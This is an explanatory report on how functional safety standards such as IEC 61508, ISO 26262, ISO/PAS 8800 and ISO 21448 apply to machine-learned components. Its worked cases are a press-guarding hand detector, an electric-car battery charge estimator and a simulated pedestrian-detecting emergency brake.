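# Safety standards for AI components in cars, aircraft, trains and industrial machines, and the use of controlled environments

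## What safety standards require and why learned components fit them badly

Cars, aircraft, trains and industrial machines can kill people when their control systems fail, so the industries that build them follow standards for functional safety, which means freedom from unacceptable risk arising from malfunctions in electrical, electronic or software systems. These standards prescribe how engineers look for hazards, how much rigour each protective function needs and what evidence is required before the product goes into use. Committees wrote most of them for programs that people specify in advance and then write line by line.

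A learned component gets its behaviour from examples. Developers collect, for instance, street photographs in which people have marked the pedestrians, and a training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs match the marks. Nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like. Engineers now propose or use such components to estimate the charge of car batteries, trigger emergency brakes and steer trucks through mines, but they have to justify them under rules that assume a written program. They can look for new kinds of evidence about the component, and can also restrict where the machine works so that it meets fewer situations nobody foresaw.

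### The common method, on one machine

Safety standards follow much the same method in every sector, which a hydraulic press can illustrate. A worker feeds metal sheets into the press by hand, and its ram comes down and shapes them. A light curtain, a row of infrared beams, stands in front of the opening. When a hand breaks a beam, a controller shuts the valve that drives the ram.

The engineers first identify the hazards: the ram can crush a hand, a sheet can fly out, or a hose can burst. They then rate the risk of each. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety risk as a function of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and treats a system as safe when that risk is below what society tolerates in the given context. An amputation is severe and the worker reaches under the ram several times a minute, so the risk from an unprotected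 press is far above any tolerable level. The light curtain must reduce the risk to a tolerable level. The larger the reduction needed, the higher the light curtain's integrity level, which sets how rigorously the engineers must design, test and document it. This example assumes a rating of SIL 3, the second-highest of four safety integrity levels.

The engineers then write requirements precise enough to test. Suppose the curtain stands 400 millimetres in front of the ram and a hand moves at 2 metres per second. The hand reaches the ram 200 milliseconds after it breaks a beam. If the valve and ram need 120 milliseconds to come to rest, the electronics have 80 left, so the controller must remove the current from the valve within 80 milliseconds of any beam being broken during the downstroke. The engineers number this requirement and link it to the software module that implements it, the lines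 of code in that module and the tests that exercise them. One test breaks every beam in turn and times the response. Reviewers can follow the links in both directions to find requirements without tests and lines of code that serve no requirement. Test tools also record which statements and branches the tests executed. This record, called structural coverage, reveals code that no test has run.

All of this goes into the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the press is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The top claim might cover use by one trained operator, indoors, with sheets up to a certain size. Narrower claims about each hazard support it, and calculations, test records and inspection reports support those claims. According to the National Academies, the argument holds only while the system works in surroundings similar to those its designers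 considered.

### One parent standard, and a separate line in aviation

The general standard behind this method is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Committees use it to write standards for their own sectors, and developers apply it directly where no sector standard exists (IEC, 2026). In a draft of its software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the contents list follows the order of the press example, from the requirements specification through architecture, detailed design and code to module tests, integration tests, validation and assessment.

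The rail standards, the machinery standard IEC 62061 and the car standard ISO 26262 all descend from IEC 61508. ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery risk assessment, refers to IEC 61508 on software (*AI at work*, 2021). Aviation software follows DO-178C. The National Academies list DO-178C among the standards that expand on IEC 61508, but *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (Sovrano and Masetti, 2022) places it in a parallel family. The dates support Sovrano and Masetti, since DO-178 first appeared in the early 1980s and IEC 61508 only in 1998.

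Each integrity level corresponds to a band of tolerable failure rates, measured in dangerous failures per hour for functions that work continuously or that people rely on as often as the light curtain. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, gives the band for SIL 4. Lohn (2020) compiled approximate limits for the other levels in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, and these limits rise tenfold with each lower level.

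| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average running time per failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

A separate scale measures failures per use for functions that rarely act, such as an emergency shutdown. On that scale, SIL 4 allows between one failure in 10,000 uses and one in 100,000. Car and aircraft standards use letters that run in opposite directions, so the strictest level is ASIL D for cars and DAL A for aircraft. Lohn's rough comparison puts ASIL D at about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour and DAL A at about 10⁻⁹.

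These numbers apply to random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out, whose frequency the maker can estimate. A programming mistake is in the product from the first day and causes a failure each time the triggering conditions arise, so DO-178C warns, in a passage that Lohn quotes, against quantifying software errors the way engineers quantify random hardware failures. The standards therefore regulate how software is developed and tested. IEC 61508-3, the software part, contains tables of design and test techniques with a recommendation for each SIL. A developer who applies the right ones with the right rigour may claim the level without anyone measuring whether the program fails less than once in ten million hours.

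### What a learned component breaks

Suppose the manufacturer replaces the light curtain with a camera and a neural network that recognises hands. This system could tell a hand from a sheet of metal, whereas a light curtain stops the press for either. The hazard and the SIL stay the same. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) points out that the rating treats the control system as a black box and depends on the consequences of its failure. The difficulty arises at the next step, with the requirements.

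"Stop when a hand is in the danger zone" is a sound requirement for the machine, but engineers cannot refine it into conditions on pixels. They also cannot list every case, because the number of possible grey images of just 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 brightness levels, has more than 24,000 digits. The training examples serve as the specification instead, and the National Academies conclude that such a specification will always be incomplete. Between the examples, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, which means that an input between two known ones should get an output between theirs. Some learning methods have difficulty guaranteeing this.

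A partial remedy is to write requirements for the data. The National Academies propose that designers break the operating conditions into a catalogue of scenarios and state how many examples each learned component needs for each scenario and how those examples must vary. For the press, the examples might vary in skin tone, sleeves, gloves, lighting and wrist angle. An assessor can check a data set against these requirements. But the requirements are still a matter of judgement, and if nobody thought of a bandaged hand, no check on the data will reveal the gap.

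A high score on the available data does not show that a model is right, as Braband and Schäbe illustrate with a textbook example. In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed four small data sets that look very different when plotted, although their summary statistics and best-fitting straight lines agree to at least two decimal places. The first scatters evenly around the line. The second follows a curve, so a line is the wrong model however much data is collected. In the third, an outlier tilts the line, and in the fourth, a single remote point determines the slope. A neural network fits data in a far more complicated way, in a space that nobody can plot.

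Traceability fails for a different reason, and the formula for the simplest useful network makes it visible:

F(x) = Σᵢ vᵢ φ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Here x is the picture as a list of numbers, φ is a fixed function, and v, w and b are the numbers that training has set. The program evaluates this formula with a short loop that multiplies, adds and applies φ, and the loop is the same whether the network recognises hands or road signs. Engineers can trace the loop to a requirement to evaluate the formula correctly and verify it by ordinary means. They cannot trace the requirement to stop for a gloved hand to a particular line of code, because that behaviour depends on the joint effect of all the weights. Mathematicians have proved that with enough terms a formula of this shape can approximate any continuous function as closely as required. This implies that a suitable network exists, but not that training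 on a particular set of pictures has found it.

Structural coverage loses most of its meaning for the same reason. Processing almost any single picture runs practically every statement in the loop, so the tool reports close to full coverage after one test. Full coverage of the light-curtain controller meant that the tests had exercised every decision the programmer wrote, but the programmer wrote no decisions about hands in the network. Mathematical proof is also of limited help because, according to the National Academies, formal methods certify robustness only against narrow classes of disturbance and do not scale to large networks. Engineers therefore fall back on testing with data, including tests of whether the network relies on accidental cues. Researchers found that one system for telling bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence for a bear.

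When the hand detector overlooks a dark glove, nothing has broken. The camera works and the code computes the formula correctly. Functional safety standards concern malfunctions, so a hazard of this kind partly escapes them, and the car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for systems that work as intended and still meet situations beyond their abilities. What decides how often such failures occur is the mix of inputs. If situation s makes up a share p(s) of all cases and the network errs in it at a rate e(s), the overall error rate is

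e = Σₛ p(s) e(s)

In an invented example, bare hands make up 99% of cases and the software makes one error in 100,000 of them. Dark gloves make up the remaining 1%, with one error in 100. The overall error rate is about 1.1 in 10,000. If the plant then buys dark gloves for everyone, the rate rises to one in 100, about ninety times higher, even though the software has not changed.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The National Academies distinguish three causes: the training data may include few examples of some operating conditions, developers may have trained the model on simulated images that differ from real ones, or rare cases may become common, as with the gloves. The last cause is especially harmful because training keeps the average error low by accepting more errors on rare cases. The same thing happens in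 medicine when a clinic uses a model trained on images from a university hospital with a very different mix of patients.

### Can a failure rate stand in for a specification?

If the way a learned component was developed cannot justify its use, its measured accuracy might. Lohn calculated how accurate it would have to be. A system that classifies ten images a second makes 36,000 classifications an hour, so even aviation's lowest graded level, one failure in a thousand hours, requires an accuracy of 0.99999997. The best image classifiers of 2020 were right on 80 to 90% of their first guesses on the standard benchmark. By the same calculation, a classifier for the press at SIL 3 would have to make fewer than three errors in a trillion images.

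Such comparisons exaggerate, or at least mix units. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* likewise compares typical accuracies of 80 to 99% with the hourly rates in the SIL table, but accuracy is the share of pictures classified correctly, while a SIL limits dangerous failures per hour. Most pictures of the press contain no hand, so an error on one of them is a false alarm, which only stops the ram. A detector that misses a hand in one frame may also catch it in the next, a tenth of a second later. But successive frames are nearly identical, so a network that misses a dark glove once will probably keep missing it. Accuracy therefore can't be compared with a failure rate without a model of the whole system. Lohn himself notes that integrity levels apply to functions, and that engineers can build a reliable function from less reliable parts if the parts fail independently.

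The gap has not closed since 2020. The National Academies judged in 2025 that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because they give little weight to rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions. Better average scores may not help much with these problems. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability across 15 models, although it tested language-model agents, which are very different from a hand detector.

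Braband and Schäbe, who work for the train and signalling manufacturer Siemens Mobility and the certification company TÜV Rheinland, nevertheless want to keep the hourly rate. They propose treating the network as a source of random failures and reserving part of the permitted rate for it. At SIL 3, dangerous failures of the hardware and network combined would have to stay below 10⁻⁷ per hour. The assessor would examine the network as a mathematical model, including the evidence that its training data are representative. The proposal fits the existing framework well, but its weak point is that the network's estimated failure rate is valid only in surroundings like those where it was measured.

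Long experience in service could in principle supply the estimate. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For λ = 10⁻⁸ and T = 3 × 10⁸ hours, that probability is about 5%, so that many hours without a failure support a SIL 4 claim with 95% confidence. Braband and Schäbe give the same number of hours for SIL 4 and observe that such records are hard to accumulate in practice. One machine would need 34,000 years to run that many hours, and a thousand machines would need 34 years. For a learned component, the hours also have to come from similar environments, and it is doubtful how many still count after the developer retrains the network.

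### Stated limits and enforced limits

Because errors depend on inputs, developers state the conditions for which they have evidence. This statement is called the operational design domain (ODD). For the camera on the press, it might specify a range of brightness, a single operator, a clean lens, and bare hands or light-coloured gloves.

Dark gloves may still appear even if the written operating conditions exclude them, so the system must detect the departure and react. The National Academies describe why this is difficult. A driver-assistance system meant for motorways in daylight and good weather can check its position by satellite, but it may need a camera to detect fog, and a learned fog detector also makes mistakes. Detectors for unfamiliar objects can fail in a subtler way, because a classifier learns only the features that separated the classes in its training data. An object that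 is new in some other respect can therefore produce the same internal signals as a familiar one. Engineers can test such a detector on kinds of novelty they know about, but they cannot check before deployment whether these resemble the ones it will encounter.

An ODD and a controlled environment can describe the same conditions, but in a controlled environment someone enforces them. The factory encloses the press, fixes the lamps, issues gloves of one colour and lets in only trained people with a key. The network then does not have to cope with dark gloves, provided nobody brings them in. Enforcement can fail, for example when a worker brings gloves from home. But engineers can specify, trace and inspect locks, lamps and access rules in the traditional way, which reduces how much they have to prove about the network.

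Many arrangements lie in between. Lohn mentions confining autonomous vehicles to sunny, dry regions, where snow is rarer although nobody controls the weather. The National Academies contrast industrial robots and warehouse vehicles, whose surroundings are reasonably predictable, with "open worlds" such as public roads, where new kinds of vehicle and object appear even inside the stated domain. The press also has a safe state, which doesn't depend on its walls. A stopped ram harms nobody, so a monitor can stop the press when it detects an unusual image. A machine without a safe state has the problem Lohn describes, that detecting an unfamiliar input reveals little about how the system will then behave.

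### What IEC 61508 contains on artificial intelligence

Papers often report that IEC 61508 bans AI. Sovrano and Masetti write that it "practically" forbids AI in many critical infrastructures. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chipmaker Analog Devices, shortens the rule to a statement that AI is not recommended above SIL 1.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which is still the published one, lists techniques for software architecture in Table A.2 of its software part. Row 5, as Braband and Schäbe reproduce it, marks "Artificial intelligence / fault correction" as not recommended (NR) at SIL 2 to SIL 4 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. A developer may still use a technique marked NR, but Annex A requires them to set out their reasons during safety planning and agree them with the assessor.

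The explanation in part 7 of the standard describes AI-based systems that forecast faults, correct them and support maintenance, with rules that engineers might derive directly from the specification. The committee therefore had rule-based programs in mind rather than trained networks. The neighbouring row, on control systems that reconfigure themselves while running, has the same rating. Braband and Schäbe conclude that the table covers AI that reacts to faults in the control system, not a network that performs the function itself. Their employers build and certify rail equipment and have an interest in a permissive reading, but the text supports their view of the table's scope.

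A learned hand detector might still fail at SIL 3. Sovrano and Masetti list the properties behind the entry: correctness with respect to the specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity, predictable behaviour and a design that engineers can verify and test. All of these are hard to achieve with a trained network, whatever its role, and the tables offer no techniques that would help. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) considers adding tables of AI-specific measures for each SIL, provided they work as well as the traditional measures do for ordinary software, but doubts that anyone could show this in practice. Learned components are not banned, but in daily work it can feel as if they are, because developers have no recognised route to approval and the assessors who must agree to their reasons have no accepted criteria for judging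 them.

The final vote on the third edition of IEC 61508 closes on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's project entry, and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The new software part keeps the requirements on traceability and gathers them into one table for the whole life cycle (IEC, 2026). On AI, the new edition clarifies its scope through "software technology classes" and otherwise refers to outside guidance. The classes come from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that sorts AI software by how far existing safety standards can be applied to it. In the 2025 draft text, BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the standard applied on its own to class I, which existing methods can handle, but to class II only together with a further specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. That specification is unfinished, and its part with worked examples was still a committee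 draft in April 2026. For the hardest class, the draft applied SILs only to the hardware that runs the software.

### Voluntary standards and binding law

None of these documents is law by itself. A company may ignore an IEC or ISO standard unless a statute, a regulator or a customer's contract requires it. In the European Union, harmonised standards are the usual link between standards and the law. The European Commission publishes a reference to each one in the Official Journal, and a manufacturer can follow it to demonstrate compliance with the relevant law. A manufacturer may demonstrate compliance in other ways, but then has more to prove. Slides from an event of the automation society ISA (2024) describe the steps from technical report to harmonised standard and include a prediction that certification bodies will in effect demand the early documents before they have any legal status.

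IEC 61508 is not a harmonised standard, but *AI at work* reports that manufacturers often use it as a reference where no harmonised standard fits. Sovrano and Masetti expected that by 2024 the EU's AI legislation would force the standard to be harmonised or replaced, but the 2010 edition is still current.

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, is binding, but it leaves vehicles, civil aviation and rail largely to their own laws. Article 2(2) exempts products under the sector laws in section B of Annex I from most of the Act's direct duties. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules under those laws. A learned braking function therefore reaches the market through vehicle type approval, and a learned flight function through aviation certification. However, AI used as a safety component in road traffic management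 counts as high-risk under the Act itself. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

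## A battery charge estimator under ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800

In December 2024 the car standard ISO 26262 gained a companion document on artificial intelligence, ISO/PAS 8800. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) applies both to a small component, a neural network that estimates how full an electric car's battery is. The researchers, from the Swedish research institute RISE, wanted to find out how an independent assessor could examine such a component.

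### What a wrong estimate can do

The state of charge is the charge left in a battery as a percentage of its capacity. No sensor measures it directly. Conventional software starts from a known value and counts the current that flows out:

SOC(t) = SOC(0) − (1/Q) ∫ I dt

Here Q is the capacity and I is the discharge current, which is negative while the battery charges. Small errors add up, so in a 100 ampere-hour battery, a current sensor that is wrong by half an ampere shifts the estimate by half a percentage point every hour. Engineers correct the count using the battery's resting voltage and models of its chemistry. But batteries behave nonlinearly, and their behaviour changes with temperature, age and discharge rate, so developers have begun to train neural networks on measurements instead.

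If the estimate is too high, the driver expects more range than the car has, and the battery may discharge too deeply. An estimate that is too low can be more dangerous, because a charger that relies on it keeps charging after the cells are full. Overcharged cells heat up, their electrolyte decomposes, and in extreme cases they go into thermal runaway, in which the heat drives reactions that release more heat. Skoglund and colleagues consider gas venting into the passenger compartment the most severe hazard and associate it with underestimates.

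### From the hazard to an ASIL

Work under ISO 26262 begins with a complete function of the vehicle, called the item. Engineers list the ways the item can malfunction, combine each malfunction with a situation such as driving or charging, and rate the resulting event on three scales. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chipmaker Qualcomm, gives the classes as follows.

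| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | – | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
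| 4 | – | High probability | – |

Exposure measures how often people are in the situation where the malfunction would hurt them. The rating does not depend on how often the component fails.

Engineers read the ASIL from a table of 36 combinations, but adding the three class numbers gives the same answer. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Lower totals give QM (quality management), meaning the developer's ordinary quality processes are enough. Half of the combinations give QM, and only one gives ASIL D.

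Skoglund and colleagues state no ASIL for the battery, but assumed ratings can show the method. For example, the battery might vent gas while the car is charging with a family inside. The gas could kill them (S3), and they can do little to stop it (C3). The result is ASIL D if the engineers judge that people sit in charging cars often enough for E4, but ASIL B for the same network and battery if they choose E2. Each step down in exposure lowers the result by one level, so limiting when or where a function works can reduce the rigour required of its developers, provided the limit holds. The US road safety agency NHTSA's *Safety Management of Automotive Rechargeable Energy Storage Systems* (2018) contains an ASIL assessment of the hazardous malfunctions of a generic battery system.

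Errors in a component rated QM can still cause harm. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a car that lets the driver take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Its perception software mistakes a similar road beside the motorway for the motorway and offers the feature there. The ratings are S2, E2 and C2, which add up to 6 and therefore give QM, yet the car could leave its lane and hit another vehicle. ISO 21448, the standard for systems that cause harm without malfunctioning, requires a further assessment of the risk when severity and controllability are both above zero.

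### Where one document ends and the other begins

ISO 26262 still covers the item as a whole, all elements without AI, and any conventional code inside the AI system. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers the AI system as a unit and the trained model within it. In the battery charge estimator, ISO 26262 applies to the sensors, the microcontroller and the routine that scales the measurements, while ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the trained network and its weights. An annex discusses where the requirements of ISO 26262 do not fit machine learning, and a 2024 draft by ISO lists the parts of ISO 26262 to adapt: system development, software and supporting processes.

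Skoglund and colleagues leave out ISO 21448 because the estimator has no complex sensors such as cameras. ISO gives a similar example, an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance, which is outside ISO 21448 but inside ISO/PAS 8800. The estimator can still have a performance insufficiency, for instance if it wasn't trained on cold batteries. ISO/PAS 8800 covers such insufficiencies using concepts from ISO 21448.

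How far ISO/PAS 8800 applies depends on the system's architecture. Skoglund and colleagues put a simple conventional monitor, called a safety cage, beside the network. The monitor reads voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate to keep a wrong value from causing thermal runaway. Because the monitor is simple, engineers can develop it to a high integrity level with ordinary methods. ISO says the document's guidance is relevant wherever safety requirements fall on the AI. If the monitor caught every dangerous failure, the network would have no safety requirements. The monitor in the study handles only some of the failures, so some safety requirements still fall on the network.

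The monitor can prevent overcharging without an estimate of the state of charge, because common lithium-ion cells are full at about 4.2 volts and a circuit can stop charging at that voltage. But it can't correct an estimate that is too high while the car is on the road, where cutting off the battery protects the cells but leaves the driver without power. If the monitor and the network share a voltage sensor that reads too low, both receive the wrong voltage. The study therefore keeps the conventional measures that ISO 26262 lists for sensors, such as comparing redundant inputs and checking whether readings are plausible together.

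### The life cycle of the model

ISO states that AI has too many applications and changes too quickly for detailed requirements on the process or the product. ISO/PAS 8800 instead describes activities that each project uses to build its own safety argument. It doesn't cover hazard analysis, so the hazards and their ratings come from the analysis done under ISO 26262.

Developers first derive AI safety requirements from the vehicle's requirements, the range of possible inputs and desired properties such as robustness, then add what safety analyses and experience in use reveal. Abbaspour and colleagues demonstrate this for the software that decides whether a car is on a permitted road. They turn one sentence calling for diverse sensing to keep the car within its ODD into nine requirements. For example, accuracy must fall by less than 1% when the satellite position is off by 5 metres. The software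 must also compute a confidence score at least five times a second, and if the score drops below 0.80, the car must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds.

The paper calls this list a proof of concept, and one of its requirements shows how difficult the step is. At least 99% of classifications must be correct, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. Software that classifies the road five times a second makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours, so 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors. The two limits are compatible only if the developers filter the output or count a long run of errors as one. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects more generally that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component, which nobody has done for cars that drive themselves with a human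 as fallback.

The translation is easier for a battery. In an invented example, the charger stops when the estimated charge reaches 100%, and laboratory tests show that the cells tolerate 104%. Near full charge, the estimate must then be no more than 4 percentage points too low. The engineers could allow one point for sensor errors and three for the network's errors.

The next step is to choose the model and the architecture around it. Skoglund and colleagues mention restricting the operating conditions, adding redundancy and using different algorithms or sensors side by side. In a car, a conventional current counter could run alongside the network, and a growing gap between their estimates would warn of an error in one of them.

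Data sets have their own life cycle, with requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance, and a safety analysis to find gaps. Abbaspour and colleagues emphasise that each AI safety requirement must be linked to its data requirements in both directions. These links restore some of the traceability that a trained network lacks.

Verification then checks whether the AI system meets its requirements, and validation checks whether those requirements achieve their purpose once the system is part of the vehicle. Skoglund and colleagues list several methods, including statistical tests with confidence intervals, tests with noisy inputs, cases chosen by experts, and searches that use the model's gradients to find inputs likely to cause errors. After a failed test, developers look for the cause in the requirements, the data or the model and return to the relevant step.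 If the network still cannot meet a requirement, the engineers have to change the vehicle's safety concept, perhaps by narrowing the operating conditions.

All of this evidence goes into an assurance argument, which is the AI system's part of the safety case. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 treats the argument as an activity for the entire life cycle, so developers should start it before the tests are finished. For the estimator, the main claim might be that the network never underestimates the charge by more than three points during charging. That claim would need evidence of small errors in the laboratory and also evidence that the laboratory conditions represent those in customers' cars, which is harder to provide.

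After the launch, the developer collects field data, periodically re-evaluates the argument and obtains a new approval before a modified model goes into cars. This makes retraining expensive. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, explain that even fine-tuning changes a model's weights and makes earlier proofs and validations obsolete. They also describe how out-of-distribution detection can check the otherwise implicit assumption that the data in operation resemble the training data.

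### What the tests showed

Skoglund and colleagues tested one item from this programme, robustness to disturbed inputs. They used a recurrent network that other researchers had trained on six discharge cycles of an LG lithium-ion cell and that performs well at 25 °C. A recurrent network processes measurements in sequence and retains some information from earlier ones. This one makes each estimate from 300 successive readings of voltage, current and temperature, all scaled to between 0 and 1.

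The computer stores each reading as a 64-bit number, with one bit for the sign, 11 for the exponent, which sets the order of magnitude, and 52 for the digits. In each run, the researchers forced one bit of one input to 0 or 1 from the start of the discharge. They left out the first two bits, which could have made the numbers large enough to crash the program. The remaining 62 bits, three inputs and two forced values give 372 combinations. They compared the estimates with and without the fault, using the root mean square error over the whole discharge and the absolute deviation of each estimate.

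Faults in the voltage readings caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature. Faults in the exponent caused far larger errors than faults in the digits. When one of the first exponent bits tested was forced to 0, the reading shrank to almost zero and the estimates deviated strongly. Forcing bits 3 through 10 to 1 had no effect because these bits are already 1 throughout the scaled data.

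The effect of the last two exponent bits, 11 and 12, depended on how full the battery was. With bit 11 of the voltage stuck at 1, significant errors appeared only below about 44% charge. This is because the number format already sets this bit to 1 for readings between 0.5 and 1. Just below 0.5 the bit is 0, and forcing it to 1 multiplies the reading by four, so 0.4 becomes 1.6. Testing this fault only on a nearly full battery would have missed these errors. For bit 12, the largest effects occurred above about 73% charge for current and below about 33% for temperature.

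Bits stuck at 0 distorted the temperature data more than the other two inputs, but the temperature errors affected the estimates least. The network evidently gives temperature less weight, so the size of an input error is a poor guide to its effect on the estimates.

The study shows that the network is sensitive to such faults, but an assessor would need more evidence. The study doesn't define how large an error must be to count as dangerous. It also doesn't test a conventional estimator with the same faults, so the results can't show whether the network is more fragile than the software it would replace. Many of the stuck-at-1 faults are easy to catch, since a reading of 1.6 on a scale that ends at 1 fails a simple range check. A sensor frozen at a plausible value would be harder to detect, and a stuck bit simulates that fault poorly. The researchers left the evaluation of the monitor to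 future work.

The training data are a larger gap. The most severe hazard arises from charging, but the data cover only discharging. Skoglund and colleagues consider the results illustrative for charging too, because an estimate that is too low at the end of a discharge is still wrong when charging begins. That is plausible for the starting error, but it gives little evidence of how the network behaves during the charge. The tests also use only corrupted readings, so they don't show how the network handles correct readings from unfamiliar conditions, where the errors peculiar to learned components would appear.

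### Why this is a favourable case, and what can still shift

The estimator has three physical inputs. Engineers know the limits of each, can enforce some of those limits and can test the range between them. Steps of 5 degrees from −20 to 60 °C give 17 temperatures. Combined with five stages of wear and ten patterns of driving and charging, these make 850 laboratory runs, which is a lot of work but possible. No comparable list exists for everything a street camera might record. A laboratory can also measure how much charge went into a cell and compare the estimate with it. In customers' cars, the voltage of a fully charged battery at rest provides a regular check.

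However, three ranges don't fully describe the input space. Each estimate depends on 300 readings of each of three quantities, or 900 numbers, and familiar values can arrive in an unfamiliar order. A range check accepts a sequence of hard acceleration and braking that never occurred in the training data, as long as each reading is within its limits.

Temperature is the most obvious source of distribution shift for a network tested at 25 °C. Many electric cars heat and cool their batteries, which can reduce this shift. If the battery management system allows fast charging only between certain temperatures, it enforces part of the stated operating conditions.

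Cooling systems do not prevent ageing, which can cause the network to underestimate a cell's charge, the more dangerous direction of error. Suppose a new cell holds 3 ampere-hours and an old one 2.4. Charging an empty cell with 1.2 ampere-hours fills the new one to 40% and the old one to 50%. A network trained on new cells may report 40% for both, underestimating the old cell's charge by ten percentage points. The voltage readings may correct part of this error, but the network does not receive the cell's age as an input. Developers can include worn cells in the training data, measure the remaining capacity from time to time or retire the model when capacity falls below a tested limit. Changing the cell supplier raises the same problem as soon as the new cells go into production.

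### The standing of ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less consensus than a full International Standard requires. ISO's catalogue has listed it at stage 90.92, "International Standard to be revised", since 10 February 2026. This means that a revision will follow, but the current edition remains published and on sale.

In 2026, the planned revision changed from a specification to a full International Standard. The proposal for a new multi-part specification did not lead to a project, and ISO recorded its Part 2 as abandoned on 16 March. ISO had received the proposal for an International Standard on 3 March, and it registered two projects on 7 October. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will contain general requirements and the safety life cycle for any AI technology.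 Further parts can then address particular methods, such as machine learning.

Both projects are at stage 20.00, the start of the work, so the 2024 text will remain the reference while the committee writes and votes on drafts. The same working group began two technical reports in June 2026, which the German standards body DIN lists as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. The second could help engineers choose error limits that are consistent with each other and with the risk to people in and around the car, a difficulty evident in Abbaspour and colleagues' nine requirements.

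## A pedestrian-detecting emergency brake with a restricted operating domain

Unlike the battery estimator, an emergency brake that recognises pedestrians relies on a camera, so it falls within the scope of ISO 21448. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned pedestrian detector in SMIRK, an open-source emergency brake developed following that standard. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real car. The safety case also predates ISO/PAS 8800 by two years. But the code, images and test results are public, so outsiders can check the safety case against them.

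### Harm without a fault

ISO 26262 assumes that a function is safe as intended and deals with faults that make the car behave differently. ISO 21448 deals with whether the intended function is itself safe. ISO (2022) defines this safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from two kinds of insufficiency. The first is an incomplete specification, for example one that leaves out an uncommon road sign. The second is a performance insufficiency, which means that the technology is too limited, for example because a sensor can't see far enough. ISO 21448 explicitly covers emergency intervention systems.

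An insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition activates it. In ISO's example, a car on a motorway misclassifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The braking system's poor classification is the performance insufficiency, which is present on every journey. The triggering condition is whatever made this sign look like a vehicle. Foreseeable misuse, such as a driver switching on a motorway function in a town, can also be a triggering condition.

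ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The examples in this table are invented.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: an adult crosses in daylight and the car brakes | Area 2: the detector misses people with low sun behind them, as tests have shown |
| Unknown | Area 4: nobody considered a person on stilts, but the detector recognises one | Area 3: nobody considered a person carrying a mattress, and the detector overlooks one |

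Developers try to shrink areas 2 and 3. For a known hazardous scenario, they can improve the system, restrict the function or hand control to the driver, and then test whether the hazard is gone. They can't list the unknown hazardous scenarios, so they search for them with long test drives and simulations. Each one they find moves from area 3 to area 2, where they can address it. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that developers must evaluate known scenarios explicitly and use statistical tests to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. It also warns that an area's size represents the number of scenarios, not their risk, so one common, deadly scenario can carry more risk than a hundred rare ones. The search continues after launch because ISO 21448 also requires field monitoring (*Towards more efficient quantitative safety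 validation of residual risk* (2025)).

Restricting the function reduces both areas at once. Excluding night-time operation removes every night-time scenario, including those nobody has thought of, but only if the brake really is off at night and the driver knows it.

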